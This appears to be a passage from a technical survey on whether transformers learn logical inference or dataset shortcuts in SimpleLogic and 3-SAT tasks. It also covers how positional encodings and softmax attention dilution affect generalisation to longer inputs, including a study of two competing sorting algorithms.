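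Accuracy in the fourth row unexpectedly rises with depth, from 53.0% to 69.2%, because the share of questions with the answer "false" also rises. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024), in *Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the experiment and broke the Rule-Priority test set down by depth. The answer is "false" for about 20% of questions at depth 0 and 76% at depth 6. Always answering "false" would score 76% on the deepest Rule-Priority questions, which is better than the model trained on Label-Priority does. The chance level for the 95.5% in the first row is also much higher than 50%.

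### How a count can stand in for a proof

In the Rule-Priority data, 49.9% of problems with 38 rules are labelled true, compared with 92.7% of problems with 80 rules. A program could therefore get more than nine in ten of the 80-rule problems right by counting the rules and ignoring their content. Zhang and colleagues call a quantity like the number of rules a statistical feature, meaning a simple count or average that correlates with the label.

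The correlation comes from the monotonicity of entailment, which means that adding rules cannot invalidate a conclusion that already follows from the existing facts and rules. If a sampler adds random rules to a problem one at a time, the answer may switch from "false" to "true", but no later rule can switch it back. For a given set of predicates and facts, the share of true answers can therefore only rise with the number of rules. The same applies to adding facts. In satisfiability problems, each added clause can remove solutions but never create one, so a problem with more clauses is more likely to be unsatisfiable.

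Other statistics are less obvious. Zhang and colleagues define a branching factor, the average number of predicates per sentence, counting a fact as a one-predicate sentence. Longer rules need more conditions to hold before they prove anything, so in the Rule-Priority data a higher branching factor goes with fewer true answers. Several statistics can also combine into one strong cue that people are unlikely to look for.

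A model that uses these cues fails on another sampler because the cues change. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, measured these cues on their own versions of the two samplers, which they balanced so that each depth has as many true as false answers. The table shows the correlation of four statistics with the answer "true", from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation.

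| Statistic | Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Number of facts | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Rules per fact | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Times the question's predicate appears | 0.43 | −0.07 |

The number of rules is associated with the same label in both, but the number of rules per fact is associated with "false" in one and "true" in the other. A classifier that had learned to rely on the second statistic would be wrong more often than right after the switch.

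Even half a million varied problems do not teach the rule itself. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that a sampler may be able to produce every possible input and still leave the rule undecided. For example, when comparing two binary numbers, "the left number is at least as large as the right" and "the left number is larger" disagree only when the numbers are equal. For random 50-digit binary numbers, that happens on average once in 2⁵⁰ pairs, so a training set of practical size would almost certainly contain no pair that tells the rules apart. Similarly, the training data contain little evidence against a shortcut that fails only on rare problems. György and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck, who co-wrote the SimpleLogic study. He started a transformer from weights that solved a logic task exactly and found that ordinary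 training on the same task could destroy the solution. Hand-built solutions such as the one for SimpleLogic prove that good weights exist, but training may not find or keep them.

### Taking the statistics out of the data

To test whether BERT used the rule count, Zhang and colleagues built a version of the Rule-Priority data in which the count does not predict the label. They required that half the problems with each rule count be true and half false, and that the distribution of rule counts and the size of the dataset stay the same.

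The simplest method is to delete surplus problems, but it distorts the data. Of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules, only 339 would survive, while nearly all of the 6,860 problems with 38 rules would stay. The sampler therefore has to produce extra problems first and delete afterwards. If a share p of the problems with a certain count are true, and p is more than half, then only a share 1 − p are false. To fill half the places with false problems, the sampler needs about

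k = 0.5 / (1 − p)

times as many problems as before. As p approaches 1, k grows without limit. Balancing all problems with up to 110 rules would have meant generating 56 million problems, or about 200 hours on a 40-core machine. Zhang and colleagues stopped at 80 rules, which covers 90% of the data and took ten times the normal sampling.

After training on the balanced data, BERT scored 68.1% on Label-Priority problems of depth 6, up from 57.3%, and 81.3% at depth 5, up from 75.0%. The ordinary Rule-Priority model scored 88.3% on balanced problems of depth 6, compared with 95.5% on ordinary Rule-Priority problems. Zhang and colleagues take this as proof that the model had been using the rule count. The evidence is good, but deleting problems by rule count also changes any statistics correlated with it, which may explain some of the effect. Removing this one cue also leaves most of the accuracy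 gap, since a model trained on Label-Priority itself scores 99.0% on the same Label-Priority problems.

Removing several cues together soon requires too much extra sampling to be practical. Zhang and colleagues worked out the minimum needed for one combination of values.

| Problems that have | Share true | Sampling needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times |
| 15 facts and a branching factor of 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 times |
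| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

Each further cue makes the label easier to predict and the missing kind of problem rarer, so the work of finding such problems grows roughly exponentially with the number of cues. Other combinations of cues may be worse. No one can list all the statistics in advance, either.

Vompa and Tammet use less computation by editing problems instead of sampling and deleting them. To make a true statement false, their program removes a rule that the proof needs and adds a decoy rule with the same conclusion. To make a false statement true, it adds a rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion. Each problem and its edited version have opposite labels but almost the same counts. In the combined data, the correlation between rule count and label falls from 0.277 to 0.019 for Rule-Priority and from 0.416 to 0.004 for Label-Priority.

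They tested the method on small eight-layer transformers trained from scratch on Rule-Priority problems to both answer directly and write proofs. With the same number of training problems, the edited twins raised direct accuracy on Label-Priority problems from 76.9% to 85.1%. Accuracy on Rule-Priority stayed almost unchanged at about 98%, so a test on the training distribution alone would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

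The twins can also make learning harder. A plain model trained only on labels scored 87.9% on its own Rule-Priority distribution without twins and 55.7% with them. Vompa and Tammet suggest that such a model relied so heavily on the cues that it had nothing left to learn from without them. They also point out that the correlations cancel because the edited problems have the opposite correlation to the originals, so a model that could tell edited problems from originals could still use the rule count within each group.

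### What a count does to larger problems

A cue of this kind can cause errors on larger problems. Suppose a classifier trains on random 3-SAT problems with 5 to 12 variables and a wide spread of clause counts. A problem with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions on average, so with 50 clauses, at most about 4% of 5-variable problems and 32% of 8-variable problems are satisfiable. A classifier that answered "unsatisfiable" for every problem with more than about 50 clauses would do much better than chance overall, but it would make mistakes on 12-variable problems, which have about five solutions on average at 50 clauses.

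A 50-variable problem in the phase-change region has about 217 clauses. The classifier would call every such problem unsatisfiable, so it would score 50% on a balanced test set. It would also fail at much smaller sizes, because at 4.3 clauses per variable, a problem with 12 variables already has more than 50 clauses.

A cutoff on the clause-to-variable ratio could fail in the other direction. The ratio at which half the problems are satisfiable falls as problems grow, from about 4.65 at 20 variables to about 4.34 at 50. A classifier that learned its cutoff at 20 variables would therefore label nearly every 50-variable problem near 4.34 "satisfiable", and would again score about 50%.

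The accuracy of Richardson and Sabharwal's T5 models fell gradually to 50% on problems with 50 variables. A fixed cutoff on the number of clauses cannot explain that gradual fall, and hard sampling made the clause count a poor predictor of the label at any one size. A mixture of real inference on small parts of a problem and weaker cues would fit better. Separate scores for satisfiable and unsatisfiable problems would show whether the models at 50% were giving the same answer to almost every problem.

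For rule entailment, Vompa and Tammet give a more direct measurement. They trained models on problems with up to 30 predicates and used a second test set with up to 60. The average Rule-Priority problem has about 35 rules in the first range and 65 in the second, so a learned cutoff of around 40 rules would push the model towards "true" on most of the larger problems. If cues like this caused the drop in accuracy with size, the edited twins should shrink it. On Label-Priority problems no deeper than the training ones, accuracy without the twins fell from 76.9% to 72.3% when the larger problems were included. With the twins, it fell from 85.1% to 79.1%. The twins raised accuracy at both sizes but did not reduce the drop, so something other than these counts probably caused it. The second test set also includes small problems, so the drop on the largest ones must be greater than these averages.

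### Replies from proofs and from other datasets

Enström and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment and found the same pattern as the original. Their model trained on Rule-Priority scored 95.9% at depth 6 on its own distribution and 50.0% on Label-Priority. Balancing the rule count raised its Label-Priority score to 57.2%, a smaller gain from a lower starting point than in 2022.

They then asked whether proofs in the training data would prevent the shortcuts. They used BART, a pretrained model about the size of BERT that can also generate text, and trained one version to write a whole proof followed by the answer. This did not help much. The version trained on Label-Priority scored 76.5% on Rule-Priority questions of depth 6, above BERT's 69.9%, but it answered "false" to almost everything, and 76% of those questions are false. It recognised only 3% of the provable statements. This is not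 quite a fair test of whole proofs, since this kind of model had trouble with the task itself, scoring only 84.5% even when trained and tested on Rule-Priority.

The second version produced one step at a time. BART read the problem and named one rule whose conditions were all among the known facts. An ordinary program then applied the rule, added the conclusion to the facts, and gave BART the updated problem. This repeated until BART answered "true" or "false". Overall accuracy was above 99.8% for all nine combinations of training and test data, including the balanced Rule-Priority set. At depth 6, the version trained on Rule-Priority got every Label-Priority question right.

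The remaining errors came mostly from pretraining and word order. BART sometimes wrote "courageous" where the rule had "fearless", or stopped early because it had proved "adorable" when the question was about "cute". In other cases it treated the conclusion of the last rule as a fact, because the facts came next in the input. More than 99% of the proofs had no faulty or missing steps.

This result shows that SimpleLogic data can teach a pretrained transformer the single step of forward chaining. It does not contradict the 2022 finding about direct prediction, because the network in the stepwise system never has to combine steps. The program keeps track of the proof and rejects rules that do not apply. The stepwise model also had nearly four million training examples, one for each step, and Enström and colleagues think this was part of its advantage.

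Another response is to compare datasets. In *Assessing Logical Reasoning Capabilities of Encoder-Only Transformer Models*, Pirozelli, José and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 21 BERT-type models on SimpleLogic, RuleTaker and two broader sets of logic questions, FOLIO and LogicNLI. Nearly all of the models scored above 95% on RuleTaker and above 90% on SimpleLogic. To test whether this ability was general, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on one dataset, froze its weights, and trained only a new classification layer on another.

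Fine-tuning on one dataset helped little on another. On SimpleLogic, a frozen RoBERTa fine-tuned on RuleTaker scored 62.9%, compared with 61.2% for one with no fine-tuning and 92.4% for one fine-tuned on SimpleLogic itself. The SimpleLogic model scored 51.0% on RuleTaker, where chance is 50%. The best transfer was from LogicNLI to RuleTaker, at 69.4%. Pirozelli and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly taught the models the statistics of each dataset. When they trained classifiers on the intermediate layers of the frozen models, SimpleLogic was the only dataset where accuracy rose in the early layers, which fits the idea that simple counts solve part of it.

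Freezing the weights makes this a strict test, because a model could have learned a correct procedure tied to one way of phrasing rules, and a new label layer could not adapt it. Length may also hurt transfer. SimpleLogic problems average 467 words in this study, against 100 for RuleTaker, and Pirozelli and colleagues truncated inputs to the model's maximum length, 512 tokens for RoBERTa. Some problems probably lost rules that the answer needed. They ran the transfer test only on RoBERTa-large and say that larger models might behave differently.

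### How far the 2022 result reaches

Later models do much better than BERT on questions like these, but mostly by writing out steps. *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders* (Roy et al., 2025) tests models on generated SimpleLogic-style questions up to depth 11. Without fine-tuning, GPT-5 answered all of them correctly and Claude Opus 4.1 answered 93%, and both can reason at length before answering. GPT-4.1, which does not, scored 64%. BERT-base, fine-tuned on questions up to depth 7, scored 71%, and the average accuracy of the fine-tuned models fell from about 90% on the shallowest questions to about 50% on the deepest. When Roy and colleagues replaced the adjectives with random strings of characters, GPT-5 stayed at 100% but Claude Opus 4.1 dropped to 65%. Since the logic was unchanged, Claude must have been getting some help from the words.

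Vompa and Tammet gave open models with about 30 billion weights both kinds of SimpleLogic problem, with one worked example and no fine-tuning. When the models had to answer at once, their accuracy on Label-Priority problems fell to about 50% from depth 2 on. When allowed to write its steps, Qwen 3 scored above 90% on both kinds. The models failed at direct prediction because they could not apply their logical knowledge without writing. The statistics of SimpleLogic's samplers cannot explain this failure, because the models had never trained on SimpleLogic.

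The 2022 experiments therefore show that a nearly perfect score on new problems from the same sampler is no evidence that a classifier has learned the procedure, even when it has enough layers to carry it out. They do not show that transformers must fail at direct prediction. Vompa and Tammet enlarged their small transformers from 8 to 128 layers, keeping the edited twins and the training on written proofs. On Label-Priority problems within their training range, up to 30 predicates and proofs of up to 6 steps, the largest models did about as well answering directly as with written steps. Beyond 6 steps, written proofs were still more accurate.

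## Unseen positions and thinning attention

Vompa and Tammet's edited twins raised accuracy on both small and large problems but did not shrink the gap between them, so surface counts do not fully explain it. A longer input also puts tokens at positions and distances from one another that never occurred in training, and each attention calculation has to find its target among more tokens. Either change can break a method that works perfectly at the training sizes.

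Both changes act through the attention score. For the token at position t, an attention head computes a query vector q. For each token i that it can attend to, it computes a key vector k and a value vector v. The score s of token i is the dot product q · k, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

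The head outputs the average of the value vectors with these weights. In this formula, n is the number of tokens the head can attend to, not the number of variables in the problem. A positional encoding changes either the vectors used to compute the score or the score itself.

### What each encoding does past the trained length

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, set out the common encodings in one notation. The oldest kind is absolute. It adds a vector p for position j to the vector e of the word that stands there:

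x = e + p

In BERT, p is one row of a 512-row table that the model learns during pretraining. Token 513 has no row, so BERT cannot read it. This is why Schlegel and colleagues had to stop at 45 sentences. Adding rows would not help without more training, because the new vectors would still hold their random starting values, as *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024) points out.

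The original transformer calculated p instead of learning it, filling the vector with pairs sin(ωj) and cos(ωj), each pair with its own frequency ω. The formula gives a vector for any position, but past the training range it produces combinations of values that the later layers were not trained on. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) compares this encoding with a simple linear one on a task that requires tracking a changing state. The two were about equally accurate at the training length of 40 tokens, but the sine-and-cosine encoding was much worse at 80.

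T5 leaves the word vectors alone and adds a learned number b to the score, which depends only on how far apart the two tokens are:

s = q · k + b(bucket(d)), where d is the distance

With T5's standard settings of 32 buckets and a maximum distance of 128, the buckets for a model that attends only to earlier tokens are:

- d, if d is below 16
- 16 + ⌊16 × ln(d/16) / ln(128/16)⌋, if d is from 16 to 127
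- 31, if d is 128 or more

T5 learns a separate position bias for each short distance, while distances from 40 to 45 share one and all distances from 128 up share another, so no distance is left undefined. In the worked 3-SAT example, the average gap between two mentions of a variable grows from about 40 tokens at 10 variables to about 200 at 50, and T5 has a trained bias for both distances. The bias alone cannot distinguish 200 tokens from 2,000, but this should do little harm because the order of the clauses doesn't affect satisfiability. T5 still fell to chance at 50 variables, and undefined positions are unlikely to be the cause.

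ALiBi, the encoding in the language model BLOOM, subtracts a penalty that grows in a straight line with distance:

s = q · k − c × d

The constant c differs between heads, from 1/2 down to 1/256 in a layer with eight heads. At a distance of 200, the head with the smallest c subtracts only 0.8, but the head with the largest subtracts 100, which leaves the token with almost no weight. At 2,000, even the head with the smallest c subtracts 7.8, which multiplies a token's weight relative to a near one by about 0.0004. The formula can be applied at any length, but it favours recent tokens, and a contradiction in a list of clauses can involve sentences at opposite ends of the text.

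Most current language models use rotary encoding. It splits the query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head multiplies a rotated query by a rotated key, only the difference between the two positions t and i matters:

s = Σ |qₘ| |kₘ| cos(φₘ + ωₘ(i − t)), with ωₘ = 10,000^(−2(m − 1)/D)

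The sum runs over the pairs m, φₘ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation, and D is the number of values in the query.

In a head with 64 values, or 32 pairs, the fastest pair turns one radian per token and goes full circle about every six tokens, so even short training inputs cover all its angles. The slowest pair turns only 0.00013 radians per token, which is about 4 degrees over 512 tokens and about 20 degrees over 2,600 tokens, roughly the length of a 50-variable problem. The weights that multiply this pair were trained only on angles between 0 and 4 degrees.

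Slowing the rotation can keep the angles in range, but *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) explains why this does not fully solve the problem. If the test input is s times as long as the training inputs, every method of this kind has to slow the slowest pairs by a factor of about s. Heads that match tokens by content rely mostly on those pairs, so the correction shifts their attention, and the shift is largest for distant tokens. With YaRN, a popular correction, a model could still predict ordinary text past its training length, but only about as well as a model that cut off the start of the text, and it failed to retrieve information from the part beyond the training length.

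### Leaving position out

Kazemnejad and colleagues also tested models without any positional encoding. They trained decoder-only transformers, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, from scratch on ten tasks such as copying, addition, sorting and the odd-or-even question. Each model had about 107 million weights. In the tasks they generated themselves, training examples had lengths up to 20 and test examples had lengths up to 40.

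Nearly every model was almost perfect at the training lengths, so the differences appeared only on longer examples. Rotary and sine-and-cosine encodings did poorly there, ALiBi came in the middle, and T5's buckets were the best of the explicit encodings. Models with no encoding matched or beat T5's buckets. (Altabaa and colleagues extended this kind of comparison in 2026 to nine encodings and 27 causal configurations.)

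A decoder can work without a positional encoding because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which provides information about order. Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a single layer is enough to recover positions. If the start-of-text marker carries a 1, every other token carries a 0, and each token attends equally to itself and everything before it, the average at position t is 1/t. The layer's feed-forward network can then convert 1/t into t. In their trained models, the attention patterns of those without an encoding most resembled the patterns of those with T5's relative-position buckets.

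This remedy would not work for most of the classifiers in the satisfiability and rule experiments, because BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and T5's encoder attend in both directions. Without positional encodings, such a network has no information about word order, so it could not distinguish "If rough then green" from "If green then rough".

Pretraining also changes how much the encoding matters. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained three models of more than a billion weights on computer code, with inputs of 1,024 tokens. Past that length, the rotary model's predictions collapsed, while the ALiBi model and the one with no encoding kept predicting well up to almost twice the training length. When they fine-tuned these models on the ten small tasks, all three did equally well, because the test examples were much shorter than 1,024 tokens. Whether a pretrained model meets unseen positions therefore depends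 largely on its pretraining length. A T5 classifier goes well past that length when it reads a 2,600-token problem, but stays within it when moving from 100 tokens to 400.

Later work has tried to separate the effect of unseen positions from that of unseen distances. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) kept every input at 256 tokens and varied only the distance the model had to bridge. Their eight-layer decoders had to copy ten tokens after a delay, which was 15 to 25 tokens in training and could be shorter or longer in testing. All the models were accurate within the training range. Outside it, models with no positional encoding did best and those with rotary encoding did worst. Every position in the input was familiar, so part of rotary encoding's weakness must come from unseen distances between related tokens. Widening the range of training delays helped,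 but each extra delay brought less improvement outside the range.

When Gelberg and colleagues trained language models with half a billion weights on 16 billion tokens of web text, the model without positional encoding predicted text less well throughout training. They attribute this to the first steps of training, when all word vectors are nearly alike. A decoder without positional encoding then spreads its attention almost evenly, and the training signal that would teach it to prefer, say, the previous token is very weak. Rotary encoding provides that preference from the beginning.

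They therefore trained with rotary encoding for the first 14 billion tokens and without it for the last 2 billion. The resulting model, DroPE, matched an ordinary rotary model at the training length. The table shows how often, in per cent, each model found information hidden in texts twice as long as its training inputs.

| Encoding | Several keys | One key | All values of one key |
|---|---|---|---|
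| Rotary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rotary, corrected with YaRN | 17.8 | 0.5 | 14.6 |
| ALiBi | 5.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| None | 9.2 | 36.2 | 21.4 |
| Rotary, removed late in training | 28.0 | 41.6 | 23.3 |

The same step works on an existing model. Gelberg and colleagues removed the encoding from a version of SmolLM, a small public language model with 360 million weights, and continued its training at the original length. The modified model found a hidden item 74.9% of the time, compared with 48.3% for the original model with YaRN and 0% for the original alone. They tested retrieval, question answering and summarisation, none of which requires many steps of inference, so the gains might not carry over to logic problems.

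*Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports that when models train on short examples of one task and longer examples of a related task, those with rotary encoding generalise better to longer examples of the first task than those with no positional encoding.

Another approach keeps the encoding but exposes the model to large positions during training. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) numbers the tokens of a short training sequence with random increasing positions from a much wider range, so that a 40-token sequence can include position 450. Models trained this way on up to 40 tokens did well on lengths from 41 to 500. Training on the short sequences ran at 168 steps per second, compared with 22 for training directly on sequences of up to 500 tokens. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*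 (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) draws the positions from a continuous range instead of whole numbers, and reports better results on longer inputs with sine-and-cosine, rotary and ALiBi encodings.

### Longer formulas in temporal and propositional logic

*Teaching Temporal Logics to Neural Networks* (Hahn, Kreber and colleagues, 2020) appeared to show that transformers could extend to longer logic problems without much trouble. The study mainly used linear-time temporal logic, which engineers use to specify how a system should behave over time. Its formulas can require that something always holds, holds at some later point, or holds until something else does. For example, a formula might require that a holds until b does, and that a holds until b is false. A solution is a sequence of states that makes the formula true. Here it could start with a state where a is true and b is false,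 followed by one where b is true, after which anything may happen.

They trained small transformers from scratch to write such solutions. The training set had 800,000 random formulas with at most 35 symbols, counting variables and operators. A checker accepted any correct solution, even if it differed from the solver's. They repeated the experiment with propositional logic, where the solution is an assignment of truth values. The table gives the percentage of correct solutions. The longer formulas have 35 to 50 symbols.

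| Logic | Training sizes | Longer, standard encoding | Longer, tree encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 98.5 | much lower | 92.2 |
| Propositional | 96.5 | 75.7 | 86.1 |

The transformers stayed accurate because of the tree encoding. With the standard sine-and-cosine encoding, accuracy dropped sharply on the longer formulas in both logics. In propositional logic, the two encodings worked equally well within the training sizes, so tests at those sizes would not have shown the tree encoding's advantage.

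A tree encoding describes a symbol's place in the structure of the formula instead of its place in the line of text. In "a and not b", "and" is the root, "a" is its left child, "not" is its right child, and "b" is the child of "not". *Trees in transformers* (2021) explains that the encoding gives the root a vector of zeros and every other symbol a vector built from its path from the root, such as "right, then left". A formula that grows from 35 to 50 symbols gains 15 new positions in the line, but many of its new symbols can sit on paths that already occurred in training. *Empirical Study of Transformers for Source Code* (2020) notes that the method relies on trees that are not too deep and on symbols with few children. The method also needs a formula already parsed by a program, and a paragraph of rules in English does not come with such a parse.

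The test is also easier than a satisfiability test at 50 variables. The random formulas never had more than five different variables, even as the text grew longer. Every formula had a solution, so the model only had to produce an answer that a checker could verify, without deciding between "sat" and "unsat". When Hahn and colleagues trained on random temporal formulas and tested on common engineering patterns of similar length, accuracy was 24.7%, and it was 38.5% when they swapped the training and test sets. Changing the kind of formula therefore reduced accuracy far more than adding 15 symbols did with the right encoding.

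### More tokens competing for attention

A perfect positional encoding would still leave attention with more tokens to choose from. Suppose that exactly one token matters to a head, that it scores s + Δ, and that each of the other n − 1 tokens scores s. The softmax gives the relevant token a weight of

e^(s + Δ) / (e^(s + Δ) + (n − 1)e^s) = e^Δ / (e^Δ + n − 1).

The common score s cancels out, so the weight depends only on the advantage Δ and the number of tokens. With Δ = 5, e^Δ is about 148, so the weight is about 0.9 with 16 tokens but only about 0.13 with a thousand. The table gives the weight for two values of Δ, and the Δ needed to keep the weight at 0.9.

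| Tokens n | Weight, Δ = 5 | Weight, Δ = 8 | Δ needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 4.9 |
| 256 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| 1,024 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 9.1 |
| 4,096 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 10.5 |

The advantage Δ needed to keep the attention weight constant grows only with the logarithm of n, by about 0.7 for each doubling. But training on short inputs does little to increase Δ beyond what those inputs require. At 16 tokens, raising Δ from 5 to 8 increases the weight only from 0.91 to 0.99.

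In the 3-SAT example, each variable appears about 13 times in both problem sizes. If a head attends to all the other clauses that mention carrots and gives each mention an advantage of 5, the 13 mentions receive about 80% of the weight in a 500-token problem and 43% in a 2,600-token one. The rest goes to unrelated words.

The hand-built BERT for SimpleLogic has the same weakness. It finds a matching predicate by multiplying similarity scores by a large constant. If the constant is 30, a predicate that nothing has proved yet scores 30 × 1 against its own copy and at most 30 × 0.75 against any other predicate, an advantage of at least 7.5. The largest SimpleLogic problems have 150 facts and rules, so at most 8% of the attention goes to the wrong ones. With 1,500, up to 45% could. In that worst case, if the wrong ones are all proved, the head outputs 0.45 for the unproved condition instead of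 nearly 0. If a rule has two true conditions and this one, its total is 2.45, and the network wrongly counts its conclusion as proved. A larger constant would fix this, but for any fixed constant, a large enough problem still breaks the circuit.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this holds for transformers in general. If all scores lie between L and H, with spread δ = H − L, then every token's weight lies between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n. As long as δ stays fixed, every weight shrinks on the order of 1/n. The paper also shows that δ is bounded. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors fit inside a bounded region. Each later layer either applies a continuous function to these vectors or averages them, and both operations keep the vectors within a bounded region. This limits δ in every head of every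 layer, whatever the length of the input.

The length at which a head fails depends on its spread, δ, and the proof does not give that length. Veličković and colleagues measured δ in two versions of Google's open model Gemma on a file of about 4,000 tokens of code. In the smaller version, it averaged 5.7 and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8. At 4,000 tokens, a head with the average spread can give any single token at most 7% of its weight, while a head with the largest spread can give one token more than 99%. Some heads can therefore stay sharp at lengths far beyond those in most logic tests, and whether a classifier fails depends on which heads its method uses.

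They also trained a small network with one attention head to report a property of the largest item in a set, using sets of at most 16 items. They then tried an adaptive temperature, which sharpens the softmax when the attention weights are too evenly spread. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Items | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 98.6 | 94.3 | 81.3 | 53.8 | 22.6 | 12.4 |
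| Adaptive temperature | 98.6 | 94.5 | 82.1 | 57.7 | 24.9 | 14.0 |

The correction raises accuracy by at most about four points. In large sets a wrong item sometimes scores highest, and putting all the attention on the top-scoring item would then lower accuracy. The correction sharpens the weights only partly, which can raise the attention on the right item even when another item scores higher. The same correction improved accuracy on nearly all of thirty textbook algorithms, such as sorting, across a range of problem sizes when it was built into Gemma's fine-tuning on them.

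A more direct repair gives irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero, so that their number no longer matters. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, replace the softmax with a function that does this. Opper (2025), in *TRA*, argues that thinning attention and unseen positions make each other worse, because a learned bias for an unfamiliar distance can raise the weight of an irrelevant token if that weight is not already zero. Opper's mechanism removes irrelevant tokens completely and then measures distance only among the rest, which substantially improved decoders' performance on longer inputs.

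### Two ways to sort a list

*Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues, October 2026) shows how these effects depend on the particular solution that training finds. The study trained small decoders to write out lists of distinct whole numbers, usually between 1 and 256, from smallest to largest. Each model had two layers with one attention head per layer and no positional encoding. Training lists had 16 numbers, and test lists had up to 256, which is every number in the range. At each step, a model of this kind has to find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it has just written.

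Gatmiry and colleagues trained models to sort lists of 16 numbers until every model sorted them perfectly and the error was close to zero. When they switched off attention in the second layer, some models still sorted perfectly and others got almost every list wrong. They call the first kind single-stage, because it uses only one attention layer, and the second kind two-stage. Both kinds were equally accurate at the training length, but on longer lists the two-stage models stayed almost perfect and the single-stage models failed.

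Both kinds of model were trained on the same data and differed only in their random starting weights. When these weights had the same scale in both layers, 26% of the models became two-stage. Raising the second layer's scale from 0.01 to 0.013 increased this to 100%, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 instead reduced it to zero. Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the layer with the larger weights starts learning sooner, and that a first layer that solves the task early leaves the second with nothing to learn.

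Single-stage models fail on long lists because of the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list. If a list has K numbers out of N, the average gap is (N + 1)/(K + 1), and on average K/N of the gaps equal 1.

| List length, from 256 numbers | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 15.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Share of gaps equal to 1 | 6% | 25% | 50% | 100% |

In a list of 16, the next number above 40 is typically near 55, and no similar number competes with it for attention. In a list of 128, numbers such as 41, 43 and 44 may all be present, and attention has to separate very similar candidates. Short lists occasionally contain a gap of 1, but they hardly ever contain long runs of neighbouring numbers. For lists of 32, Gatmiry and colleagues put the chance of a completely consecutive list at about 10⁻³⁹. Handling such runs badly therefore adds almost nothing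 to the training loss.

Single-stage models have this weakness even without an increase in length. They could not sort a short list of consecutive numbers, although they sorted random lists of the same length perfectly. Their attention spreads over several candidates, and later parts of the network pick the right one. At the training length, about 3.6 numbers each received more than 4% of the attention, compared with about 1.5 in either layer of a two-stage model. At eight times the training length, the figure was 8.7 for single-stage models and 3.1 for the first layer of two-stage models.

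The two-stage models use different layers for different gap sizes. With the second layer's attention switched off, most of them still got every gap of 1 right, so their first layer can handle close neighbours alone. For larger gaps they rely on the second layer. The researchers confirmed this by forcing each layer to attend to a chosen number and checking whether the model then wrote that number. For large gaps, forcing the second layer's attention almost always changed the output, while forcing the first layer's had almost no direct effect.

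The first layer also seems to narrow the search for the second. When the current number was 250 and the researchers made the first layer attend to some larger number x, the second layer usually attended to a number between 250 and x. Searching a short interval is easier than ranking the whole list. In two-stage models at ordinary gaps, the first layer attended most to the correct next number about 86% of the time, and the second layer did so about 99.5% of the time.

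Training on longer lists made even single-stage models reliable on small gaps. Models trained on lists of 64 could sort a completely consecutive list, but they began to fail at smaller gaps than models trained on short lists, because large gaps had become rare in their training data. Longer training lists thus shift the weakness from small gaps to larger ones. Two-stage models trained on lists shorter than 16 did not generalise reliably to longer lists.

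The advantage of using both layers also depends on the task. When Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same kind of network to find only the smallest number in a list of 16, drawn from 1 to 4,096 with duplicates allowed, single-stage models did better on longer lists. The two-stage models made errors when many numbers lay close to the minimum, which is rare in a list of 16 and common in a long one. However, the two-stage models did better on lists with many duplicates. Duplicates are difficult because their weights add up in the attention formula. If the minimum scores a₁ and each of r copies of the next smallest number scores a₂, the minimum outweighs the copies together only if a₁ − a₂ is greater than ln r. In a third task, which repeatedly picks the largest coin that fits a remaining sum, reliance on both layers was again associated with better results on larger problems, though less clearly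 than in sorting.

In each task, the inputs that a solution handled badly were rare at the training length, and the solution generalised to longer lists only if those inputs stayed rare. Typical random 3-SAT problems also change with size. As problems grow, any two variables share a clause less often, so a method that relies on clauses with two variables in common would find fewer of them.

The sorting failure may not occur in the same form in larger models. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads instead of one, every model was single-stage and generalised to longer lists. Single-layer networks with two heads also generalised. BERT-base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers and starts from pretrained weights instead of random ones. Gatmiry and colleagues leave open whether the solutions that larger models learn from natural data also depend on their starting weights.

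## Which computations extend to any length

The sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues could learn the same task in a way that extended to longer lists or in a way that did not. With other tasks, the outcome depends more on the task itself. Small transformers readily learn to spot a 0 in a short string of bits and can then do so in a much longer one, but they keep failing to tell whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s. Researchers have proposed several theories to predict which tasks will extend, most of which assume that the model answers in a single pass, as the satisfiability and rule classifiers do.

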